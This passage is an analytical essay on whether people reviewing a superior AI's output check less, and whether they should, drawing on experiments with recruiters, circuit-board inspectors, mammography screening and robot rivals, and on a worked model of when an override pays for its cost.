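Dell'Acqua ran an experiment with 181 professional recruiters from an online freelancing platform. They earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whether each applicant was good enough at maths to interview. The applications described real people who had taken a maths test in an international survey of adult skills, so every decision had a right answer.

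Dell'Acqua randomly gave the recruiters an AI that was always right, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. He told them in the instructions roughly how accurate it was. They assessed four applications unaided and then eight with the AI, getting feedback after each. The results come from the last 32 applications, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

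The table adds the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without AI. The accuracy score combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, so a confident correct answer gets 10 and a confident wrong one gets 1.

| AI | Seconds per application | Clicks per application | Agreement with the AI | Correct decisions | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 8.1 | – | 72.3% | 7.08 |
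| 75% accurate | 30.2 | 8.7 | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| 85% accurate | 18.8 | 8.2 | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Always right | 18.8 | 8.1 | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 60% longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. They did not click to open significantly more parts of the application, so they seem to have looked at about as much information and thought about it for longer.

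Recruiters with the 85% AI spent almost as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, so they were less asleep than the paper's title suggests. Most of the gap between the two AI groups exists because the weaker AI made people work harder. The model does not predict this, since it implies that people with no AI should work hardest because they have no recommendation to rely on. Perhaps recruiters who disagree with an AI stop to think about which of them is wrong, and they disagree more often with a weaker AI.

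The model predicts behavior even less well for the AI that was always right. Recruiters were told in the instructions that its recommendations were correct more than 99% of the time, so they had almost nothing to gain from checking. They still spent 19 seconds on each application and overruled the AI on about 15% of them. This was more effort than the incentives justified, and it made their decisions worse.

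Both fallible AIs were also more accurate than the unaided recruiters, a situation the model excludes. The 85% AI alone would have been more accurate than the recruiters who used it.

The evidence on accuracy is weak. Recruiters with the 75% AI made the right decision one percentage point more often than those with the 85% AI, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about half the time. The gap in the accuracy score is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Since the two groups were right about equally often, recruiters with the weaker AI may mainly have been better at knowing when to be confident, which is useful but a different skill from catching the AI's errors.

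The published figures are also hard to reconcile. If the 75% AI was right on exactly 75% of the applications, 53% agreement and 75.4% correct decisions together imply that recruiters were right on about 95% of the cases it got wrong. The figures are regression estimates and may not combine exactly, but 95% is hard to believe when the instructions described those cases as close calls and unaided recruiters were right on only 72% of all applications.

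Another weakness is that the description of the AI varied along with its accuracy. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the instructions described the 85% AI as performing "very well" and making "a few mistakes", while the 75% AI performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Collins suspects that the percentages had no effect and doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the result for time. An experiment that changed only the percentage would test his suspicion.

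The weaker AI mostly helped recruiters with a lot of experience. It raised their share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points and the other recruiters' share by 0.4. The AI that was always right helped experienced recruiters less than the others, with gains of 10.9 and 16.8 points. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced people are more willing to overrule an AI, which helps only if the AI makes mistakes that they can spot.

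Popular accounts overstate the evidence. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking" and says that recruiters with the weaker AI learned its weaknesses and improved. But their advantage over unaided recruiters was 3.3 percentage points in the first half of the 32 applications and 3.1 in the second, so there is little sign that they were still learning. Their extra time per application fell from 12.5 seconds to 7.8, which suggests the extra effort was already fading.

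### Deliberate delegation

The recruiter in Dell'Acqua's model decides to check less. Real reviewers might also check less because they expect someone else to do the work, or because their attention drifts without their noticing. The cause matters because reviewers who have chosen not to check can check more when the stakes rise, while those who think they are checking have no reason to change.

Some people describe choosing to check AI's work less. Before running their experiment on silent defects, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without much thought. One described checking an AI's work until it had proved itself and then deciding, "I can offload this." Another knew that skipping checks was a bad habit and blamed a lack of discipline. Several said they looked harder at important work and let minor things through.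 *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 users, found the same pattern. These self-reports probably overstate how deliberate people were, because people can't report lapses they never noticed.

Delegation can also change the kind of oversight a person does. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. This is roughly what we would expect if experienced users preferred stepping in when something looks wrong to approving every step. The data do not show that they step in at the right moments.

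It is hard to tell from field data whether reviewers who check less have made a good decision or fallen into a bad habit. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests on GitHub over seven months in 2025. The reviewers approved 30.1% of requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose more, from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

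In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The AI-written requests were not getting shorter either. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers inspect less after many good experiences. Their evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most were also the ones whose comments fell most.

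That pattern is weak evidence of habituation. People usually comment on code because they want something changed, so a reviewer who approves more requests will write fewer comments even if they read every line. The four main coding agents also received updates during 2025. If the updates improved the code, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and comment less. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and say they cannot rule this out. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, so the reviewers may just have been busier.

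### Social loafing and the circuit boards

Social loafing means trying less hard on a shared task than on the same task alone. Like deliberate delegation, it can be a response to incentives, but to different ones. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek et al., 2023) summarises research finding that people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when they do not value the task, when a co-worker performs well and when contributions overlap. A reviewer who delegates should start checking again if the AI begins to make more errors. One who loafs should also try harder if the employer makes each person's contribution visible, even if the AI's error rate stays the same.

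Double-checking encourages loafing because the checkers' work overlaps by design. In an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey, two people inspected the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often, and so missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. This also fits the view that checking was no longer worth the effort, since there was very little left to find.

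Cymek and colleagues tested the same idea with a robot. They asked 42 students to inspect 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Half worked alone. The others received the boards after a robot arm appeared to have inspected them and marked the defects in red, though the researchers had prepared the marks themselves. These students had to correct the marks and find anything the robot had missed. The images were blurred except for a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students looked at and for how long.

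The robot's marks were perfect for the first 240 images, but it missed five defects in the last 80. Students who worked with the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students who worked alone found 4.2. Overall, the robot marked about 95% of the 96 defects and the students who worked alone found roughly 80%, so the robot counts as superior.

The students who worked with the robot did not appear to be making less effort. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board and sped up with practice, from about 19 seconds per image to 11, with no significant difference between them in area or time. Both groups also said that they had tried hard, felt responsible and done well. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept moving the square over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed.

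That is plausible, but nobody measured the students' attention directly. Practice could also explain the result. By the time the robot failed, students who worked alone had searched 240 images for defects themselves. The others had seen just as many defects, but always with a red mark on them, and may have been worse at spotting an unmarked one even at full attention. They also had good reason to think that unmarked defects were extremely rare.

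The difference of 0.9 defects is also statistically fragile. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Each student had only five chances to catch a robot error, and each group had about 20 students.

It is also unclear whether this was social loafing. The study had no group that saw the same marks without thinking of the robot as a teammate, so the marks alone could have caused the drop. Students who were loafing would be expected to search less or feel less responsible, but these students did neither. A lapse of attention fits the results at least as well.

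People may feel more responsible when their partner is an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) asked people how responsible they were for a moral failure by their team. Those who worked with an AI rated themselves 47.8 on average, compared with 40.8 for those who worked with another person. This counts against the idea that people loaf beside an AI because they can blame it. But the ratings came after something had gone wrong, and the circuit-board students show that people can feel responsible for a task and still miss things.

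### Automation complacency and unnoticed inattention

Researchers studied this problem in cockpits long before language models existed. They use the term "automation complacency" when people monitor a machine less closely after it has proved reliable. The term describes the behavior, whether or not it is deliberate.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency about automation worsens performance. Forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice when the system missed one. For some participants the system's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about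 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system varied.

That experiment mainly compared steady with changing reliability, and a consistently mediocre system counted as steady, so it does not show that people monitor a good system less closely than a bad one. The result suggests that people monitor less closely when they have no reason to revise their opinion of the machine, and a superior AI that rarely surprises anyone would give them very little reason to do so.

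Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who had nothing to do except watch for malfunctions did it very well, however reliable the system was. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation (2010)*, a review of later studies, likewise concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks competing for their attention. Complacency therefore looks partly like sensible delegation, because people with too much to do shift their attention away from the part that seems to be going well.

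The circuit-board students, however, had only one task and still missed more defects. Their shifts lasted about 90 minutes and the search was tedious, so their minds may have wandered. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested whether people's minds wander more when they supervise more reliable automation and found no relationship, though with only 16 participants the experiment could easily have missed one. If the finding is right, some inattention comes from the monotony of supervising and would remain even if the AI got worse.

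People are bad at noticing their own inattention. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that when they were busy, they "might not even realize" they were using AI mindlessly. Another noticed only after an AI cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". A very good AI rarely makes such mistakes, so a reviewer can stop paying attention for a long time without noticing.

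Experiments with language models suggest that help with checking can make this worse. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared several kinds of supporting information for people judging whether an AI's answers were true. People given an AI-written explanation with a recommended verdict accepted more of the answers and missed errors, which the paper attributes to complacency. They did not rate the explanation as more trustworthy than the other kinds of support, but they came to place more trust in the AI that had written the answers. Perhaps people infer how reliable an AI is partly from how often they agree with it. If so, a reviewer who has stopped checking will take their own approvals as further evidence that the AI does not need checking.

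Reviewers can also become more confident without catching more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight (2026)*, people who reviewed the work of a computer-using agent missed small but important errors when they had the standard record of its steps. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but no more accurate overall. Faster checking would usually give reviewers a reason to check more. But they decide whether to keep looking partly by how sure they feel, so the extra confidence could cancel out some of that benefit.

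## The view that less checking is often the right response

Reviewers may check less because they lose heart or because they decide that checking is no longer worth the effort. Whether they should check more is a separate question. According to the third view, they often shouldn't, partly because their corrections may introduce more errors than they remove.

### Recruiters against the AI alone

Collins makes this argument about the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment and compares them with the AI working alone. The recruiters were right about 72% of the time without AI, 75% with the weaker AI and 74% with the better AI. The better AI alone was right about 85% of the time. Collins calculated the recruiters' figures from regression coefficients.

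On these figures, recruiters with the better AI lost about 11 percentage points of accuracy by intervening. Collins thinks they were too engaged, if anything, and that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive. Dell'Acqua recommends full delegation only when the AI is perfect.

One of Dell'Acqua's estimates is weak evidence against Collins. It implies that following the AI more often made recruiters less accurate, based on a comparison of recruiters who had the 85% AI, and followed it more, with those who had the 75% AI. The estimated fall in accuracy is 4 percentage points with a standard error of almost 8, so the true effect could easily be a gain. The estimate is also of little use to a recruiter who already has the 85% AI and can be right 85% of the time by always agreeing with it.

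### When an override helps

On a yes-or-no decision, reversing a wrong answer makes it right and reversing a right answer makes it wrong. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. If the AI is right with probability A, the reviewer overrides a share o of its decisions, and a share r of those overrides are right, their joint accuracy is

A + o(2r − 1)

Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI overrode it on about 26% of applications and got 74.4% of decisions right, which implies that only about 30% of their overrides were correct. In every 100 applications, they corrected about 8 of the AI's errors and overturned about 18 of its correct decisions. Recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI overrode it on about 47% of applications, and roughly half of those overrides were right, so the gains and losses cancelled out. Both calculations are approximate.

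The recruiters did have some ability to spot errors. If they had overridden the 85%-accurate AI at random, only 15% of their overrides would have been right. About twice that share were right, but the overrides still made the results worse.

A more accurate AI makes the 50% mark even harder to reach. The reviewer who caught 80% of errors in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs was useful partly because they never rejected a correct one. If they wrongly rejected just 1% of the 990 correct outputs, a rate most employers would consider very good, they would lose about ten good outputs to catch eight bad ones, and accuracy would fall from 99.0% to 98.8%.

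Strictly, this is an argument for overriding the AI less, since someone could check every case carefully and still overrule it only when nearly certain. But if they are almost never that certain, the checking achieves very little. Requiring near-certainty is also too strict for some kinds of review. A programmer who doubts a change can run another test before rejecting it, so a false alarm takes some time but doesn't make the code worse.

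### Humans, AI and the two together

The recruiters are one example of an old pattern. In *Humans vs algorithms*, Collins (2017) traces it to the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which began a long line of research finding that people rarely predict better than even simple statistical formulas. Giving people a good formula usually improves their predictions, but they still do worse than the formula alone.

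The broadest test of whether this holds for AI is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The differences below are in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared.

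| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |

AI helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was largest where the AI was better, as it is for anyone reviewing a superior AI. Where the person was better, the combination beat both.

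One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows the contrast clearly because it used the same design for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, close to chance, and 69% of the time with the AI. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. That seems likely. If so, reviewers are worst at choosing when to override the AI on the tasks where they most need to choose well.

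In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a reviewer does. But about 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the gain was not statistically significant. A reviewer who rewrites an AI's draft may therefore add more than one who can only accept or reject it.

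*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer evidence suggests this was not a sign that people were getting better at working with AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. By late October 2026, they had covered 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without eight outliers. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, though experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

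Doctors who can consult an AI may still miss most of the benefit it could give them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

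These experiments may underestimate people. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned whether their decisions had been right. People and AI together did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone when participants got this feedback, and 0.17 worse when they didn't. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study varied the feedback experimentally.

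Berger and colleagues also looked at how people changed over time in three studies. When people had informative feedback, they came to agree more with an AI that was better than they were. They learned, in part, to defer, which is what the less-checking view would recommend.

There is also at least one good counterexample. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed answers from 667 people to questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone got 55.5% right, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got 71%. Talking the questions through with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and together they did better than GPT-4o alone. This helped even on questions GPT-4o could not solve by itself.

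Conversation seems to have made the difference. Riedl and Weidmann ran the same kind of analysis on data from 1,621 other people, some of whom saw an AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who worked alone. A reviewer who reads a finished output is in much the same position as the people who could not reply, while one who can question a coding agent about its choices is closer to those who had a conversation.

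The evidence supports Collins's view for repetitive yes-or-no decisions where the AI is clearly better and reviewers can't discuss the case with it. It is much weaker for work where reviewers can ask questions or fix the problems they find. None of these studies shows that people who made less effort did better, since most did not vary effort.

### Fewer readings, more cancers

A large trial in Swedish breast screening is the best evidence that an organisation can cut checking without worse results. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. For half the women in the trial, an AI sent each mammogram to either one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas. About 90% of these mammograms went to only one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

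*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI-supported group and 73.8% in the other. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, meaning that 1.5% of women without cancer got a false alarm.

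The remaining cancers were found between screenings, at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result is enough to show that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse.

Lang (2023) reported in interim results that AI support reduced reading work by 44%. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same reduction for the full trial, with 61,248 readings in the AI-supported group and 109,692 in the other. Even if having the AI made radiologists relax, they still found more cancers with far fewer readings.

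Radiologists stayed in the process throughout, however, so the trial supports moving their effort to where it is most useful. It did not test removing them, because it had no group in which the AI read mammograms alone. Another Swedish study, reported by AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, found that AI alone was on par with two radiologists.

How checking is reduced also matters. The screening programme dropped the second reading only for mammograms that the AI had sorted as needing one. A reviewer who gets bored during a long shift also checks less, but may miss the riskiest case as easily as the safest. The trial is good evidence for planned reductions like the programme's, but it provides no evidence that checking less out of boredom is harmless.

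### When some errors cost more

Screening also shows why average accuracy can be the wrong measure. In the AI-supported group, radiologists recalled 1,110 women for further tests, and 338 of them had cancer. The other 772 recalls were false alarms, and screening missed cancers in about 82 other women, for a total of roughly 850 mistakes. Recalling nobody would have produced only about 420 mistakes, but all of them would have been undetected cancers.

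About 30% of those recalls were right, the same share as the recruiters' overrides. The overrides did harm because the experiment counted a wrong interview and a wrong rejection as equally bad, but the recalls are worthwhile because missing a cancer is far worse than giving a healthy woman an unnecessary test.

The override rule is easy to adjust for this. If an error that gets through costs M and a needless override costs F, overriding reduces the expected cost when

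r > F/(M + F)

If a missed error and a needless override are equally harmful, the reviewer should step in whenever the chance that the AI is wrong is above 50%. If a missed error does nine times as much harm, that threshold falls to 10%.

Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 changes to a company's systems, and ten of them are harmful. A reviewer blocks 30 changes, six harmful and 24 harmless. Each harmful change that goes through costs $10,000 to fix, and each harmless change the reviewer blocks costs $100 in delay.

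| | No reviewer | With reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes let through | 10 | 4 |
| Harmless changes blocked | 0 | 24 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Total cost of mistakes | $100,000 | $42,400 |

Only one in five of the reviewer's overrides is right, and the number of mistakes almost triples, but their total cost falls by more than half. Even if reviewing each change costs $5 of the reviewer's time, the total cost is still only $47,400. If the reviewer gets careless and catches three harmful changes instead of six, the company loses another $30,000, although accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points.

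In the same example, less checking is better if a harmful change costs $1,000 instead of $10,000. The company then loses $10,000 without a reviewer and $11,400 with one, including the reviewer's time. High stakes also don't make a reviewer better at spotting errors. A reviewer who blocked 30 changes at random would catch a harmful one less than a third of the time, and the cost of the delays would cancel almost all of the savings.

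Someone who holds the less-checking view can account for the unequal consequences of mistakes, as Lijo's model does, and still find many jobs where checking is a waste of time. But they cannot identify those jobs from an average accuracy score alone, which is what most of the experiments report. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors working with a language model did not always do better than the model alone, and called for trials whose outcome measures prioritize safety and errors.

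### Errors that repeat

An AI is also more likely than a group of people to make the same mistake many times. If ten recruiters have different blind spots, an applicant whom one underrates may do well with another, but if all ten follow the same AI, they may all reject the same applicant. Some applicants also try to exploit these repeated mistakes. Dell'Acqua mentions websites that help people get their CVs past screening software. A trick that works once will probably keep working until a person notices it.

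Catching a repeated error can be worth much more than one correct decision. Suppose only one override in ten is right, but that one leads the developer to fix a fault that would have caused 50 more errors. The ten overrides spoil nine good decisions and prevent 51 bad ones. A study that scores each case separately would count only one correction against the nine spoiled decisions, so the reviewer would appear to do more harm than good.

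Ordinary reviewers may still miss such errors. In Riedl and Weidmann's data on one-way advice, people did worse with the AI than alone on every question it got wrong, so adding more people like them would mostly have repeated its mistakes. Finding a fault also doesn't require checking every case. If it affects 2% of outputs, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example. A few careful checks by someone who can recognise the fault may be more useful than thousands of quick ones.

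### Stopping the system and answering for it

Some checks serve purposes other than accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues advise using either the human or the AI alone, whichever performs better, but this advice applies only to the kinds of performance that the experiments measured. They accept that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation, as can an AI that does not share human values. A hospital may need a doctor who can explain a diagnosis to the patient and answer for it. That doctor has to understand the case but could do the job well without ever overruling the AI.

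A person with the power to stop an AI system may go years without needing to use it. During that time they add nothing to the system's accuracy, so their salary would look like waste in a comparison with the AI alone. Their value depends on whether they would notice a serious failure and act in time. The AI's past accuracy is a poor guide to the risk of such a failure if its developer updates it, the work changes, or it starts to behave in a new way.

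The case for less checking also depends on someone knowing how accurate the AI is. Dell'Acqua had the right answer for every applicant, but employers rarely do, and they often rely on careful human checks to find out whether an AI is as good as they think. An employer who stopped all checking because the AI was better might have no way of learning if that changed.

None of these purposes requires a person to approve every output, and approving everything without reading it doesn't serve any of them. A reviewer who does this will not notice when the system needs stopping and cannot explain its decisions, and nobody can learn from the approvals how often the system is wrong.

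## Does a machine that outperforms people discourage them in the same way?

Most of the evidence for discouragement comes from people who faced other people. A superior machine might discourage them less, since few people feel humiliated when a calculator outperforms them. It might also discourage them more, because a machine never performs badly enough for them to catch up. In the disappointment model behind Gill and Prowse's contest, people respond only to their chance of winning, so a machine should discourage them exactly as much as a person with the same score would.

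### A robot arm as a rival

In *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*, Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues (2019) ran the contest with a robot arm and 60 people, nearly all of them students. Each person worked beside the robot for ten two-minute rounds. Both had to count the Gs in strings of 20 letters and put a block in the bin for the right number. A correct answer earned a point, and a wrong one locked the person out for ten seconds.

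The robot always chose the right bin, but the researchers varied its speed at random so it would score anywhere from 5 to 45. People learned the robot's projected score before each round. They competed for a random prize between $0.10 and $3.80. The two scores set the chance of winning exactly as in Gill and Prowse's contest, and a robotic voice read out the current chance every five seconds.

People scored 20.4 on average. Each extra point the robot scored lowered the person's score by 0.043 points (standard error 0.014), so raising the robot's score from 5 to 45 lowered the person's score by 1.72 points, or 8.4%. But in about a third of that range, the robot was slower than the average person. By the same estimate, replacing a robot that matched the average person with one more than twice as fast lowered the person's score by only about 5%.

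The effect per point is almost the same as the average in Gill and Prowse's data (0.045), although that estimate is less certain and comes from a different task. Judging by this comparison, a machine discouraged people about as much as another person did.

People stopped early in only 63 of the 600 rounds, and the robot's score had no statistically significant effect on how many wrong answers they gave. Mostly they worked a little more slowly. This result is hard to apply to reviewing, because putting in less effort slows down letter counting but usually speeds up reviewing, since approving something without reading it is quick.

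The size of the prize had no detectable effect on people's scores. Raising it from $0.10 to $3.80 added an estimated 1.15 points, but the true effect could be zero. This weakens an explanation based on disappointment, because people who don't care how big a prize is should not be very disappointed to lose it. Kshirsagar and colleagues suggest that people wanted to win each round for its own sake, perhaps because the voice kept reminding them of the odds. They admit that a model built on this idea would apply to few other situations.

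Each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning, however fast the robot was, but some people may also have misunderstood this. One participant reported working less hard against a fast robot because "my efforts would have less gain". That reasoning fits a ticket contest, where a stronger rival does make each unit of effort less effective. Another participant tried hardest when the odds were worst.

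### When the robot's success pays

People might slow down beside a fast robot because they see its score as a target and lose interest when they can't reach it. This "score to beat" explanation doesn't depend on loss aversion. Dreyfuss and colleagues tested it against the loss-aversion explanation by changing one sign in the formula for winning.

Pay in the first experiment was subtractive, meaning that a person's expected earnings fell as the robot did better:

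p = (own score − robot's score + 50)/100

In a new experiment with another 60 students, pay was additive, so expected earnings rose as the robot did better:

p = (own score + robot's score)/100

Each extra point a person scores raises their chance of winning the prize by one percentage point under both formulas, so people who care only about money and effort should ignore the robot. Loss-averse people should respond to it, because they value an extra point most when their chance is already good. A fast robot lowers that chance under subtractive pay and raises it under additive pay. The table shows the value of one more point to someone who has scored 20, is playing for $2 and weighs losses twice as heavily as gains.

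| Robot's score | Chance of winning, subtractive pay | Value of one more point | Chance of winning, additive pay | Value of one more point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 2.6 cents | 25% | 1.0 cent |
| 25 | 45% | 1.8 cents | 45% | 1.8 cents |
| 45 | 25% | 1.0 cent | 65% | 2.6 cents |

Loss aversion therefore predicts that a fast robot will discourage people under subtractive pay and encourage them under additive pay. The "score to beat" explanation predicts discouragement under both, because a score of 45 is equally far out of reach under either pay formula.

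Under additive pay, each extra point for the robot raised the person's score by 0.023 points (standard error 0.018). This differs statistically significantly from the fall of 0.043 points under subtractive pay (p = 0.004), which is good evidence against the simple "score to beat" explanation.

This result is weaker evidence for loss aversion, because the effect under additive pay could easily be zero. Perhaps people treat the robot's score as a target only when they are paid to beat it. A fast robot would then discourage them under subtractive pay and make no difference under additive pay, which fits the data about as well as a reversal does. Which explanation is right matters more for economic theory than for anyone employing reviewers, because on either account people stop being discouraged when the machine's success no longer costs them anything.

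The two experiments took place about nine months apart, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to a pay scheme. The groups also received different rewards for turning up. The robot's speed varied randomly within each experiment, which makes these differences less of a problem, but the two groups may still have happened to react differently to robots.

Participants' explanations of how hard they had worked support the predicted pattern, though only a minority described it. Under subtractive pay, one coder counted 17 people who said they worked harder when the robot was slower and 10 who said the reverse, while a second coder counted 20 and 6. Depending on the coder, 21 or 25 of the 60 people under additive pay said they always did their best, compared with 8 or 12 under subtractive pay.

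### People and machines as rivals

Neither robot-arm experiment included a human rival. Ferraz and Houf (2026) compared human and machine rivals directly in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation in a live auction*. They had 1,395 people bid repeatedly against an opponent for a prize of 100 points. Both bidders had to pay their final bid, but only the higher bidder won the prize. They separately varied what people read about their opponent and which opponent they actually faced.

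Telling people that their opponent was or might be human raised the typical closing price by 6.7 points, while telling them it might be an AI "trained to play optimally" lowered it by 8.8 points. Calling the opponent simply "an AI" had no detectable effect. So people seem to hold back against a rival they believe is very good, rather than against machines in general.

Holding back was often sensible. In 14% of pairs, the average closing price was higher than the value of the prize, so even the winner lost money. The AI description mainly reduced how often people raised their own bid when they were ahead. It had little effect on how often they answered a rival's bid, which is where discouragement should show. Ferraz and Houf also assigned the descriptions by session instead of by person, so other differences between sessions might explain part of the result.

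Machines may be less engaging rivals than people. Ito (2026), in *Game AI Not Fun?*, pooled nine studies of games and found that people enjoyed playing against computers considerably less than against other people. In *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026), some people with an AI exercise partner could not see its step count as a real achievement. One dismissed the figures as "arbitrary numbers", since nobody was walking. Such a rival may neither intimidate people much nor motivate them.

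### Feeling less capable

Discouragement is supposed to come from poor prospects, but working beside a better machine may also change what people think of themselves. Psychologists use the term "social comparison" for judging one's own ability by how others perform. After each round with the robot arm, people rated on a seven-point scale how confident they were in their ability to do the task.

Under subtractive pay, a robot that scored 40 points more lowered this rating by about 0.9 points (a standardised effect of −0.27), although the task never changed. The fall was nearly as large after the researchers controlled for the person's own score, so noticing that they had done worse did not fully explain it. Under additive pay, the fall was about 0.3 points (−0.08 standardised).

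A faster robot made people feel less capable even under additive pay, when it was earning them money. But they showed no sign of working less under additive pay, at least over ten short rounds. They also liked a fast robot more under additive pay and less under subtractive pay.

Yaar and Erel (2025), in *Who's Better?*, removed the link to pay. They asked 66 students to search ten cubes for two symbols while a robot dog searched the same cubes for two others. A hidden researcher controlled the dog so that it finished before, after or at the same time as the student.

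Students who finished after the dog reported lower self-esteem than the others. They also counted the symbols less accurately than students who finished before it, but took about as long. The difference in accuracy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and neither group clearly differed from the students who finished at the same time as the dog.

This resembles the result for the circuit-board inspectors, who spent as long as people working alone but missed more defects. But the cause may be stress rather than reduced effort. One student said that the dog "was very fast and it stressed me out", and stress can make people miscount even when they are trying hard. Of the 18 students who finished after the dog and described their feelings, 14 reported mostly negative ones and four reported positive ones, including one who felt "a motivation to win".

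Comparison with an AI can also make people more confident. In experiments by Taly Reich and Jake Teeny, described in Kellogg Insight, people saw the same creative work credited to either an AI or a person. Those who thought an AI had made it felt more confident that they could do such work themselves, probably because they thought less of AI's creative ability. A comparison can make people feel worse only if they believe the AI is better, and many may not believe this even when it is true.

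More confidence does not always lead to more effort. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) showed public health slogans to 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands. People who read that an AI had written the slogans were 13% less likely to contribute one of their own than people who read that a professional had, and they found the task slightly less meaningful. Nobody was competing and both groups saw the same slogans, so neither a low chance of winning nor a better rival can explain the difference.

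Feeling inferior to an AI could even make reviewers check its work more, by making them trust it less. *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), from the German internet research institute HIIG, reports that people trusted AI less when a direct comparison made them feel inferior. But distrust that comes from hurt pride is a poor guide to which outputs are wrong, so it may mostly lead reviewers to override correct ones.

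### Without a colleague watching

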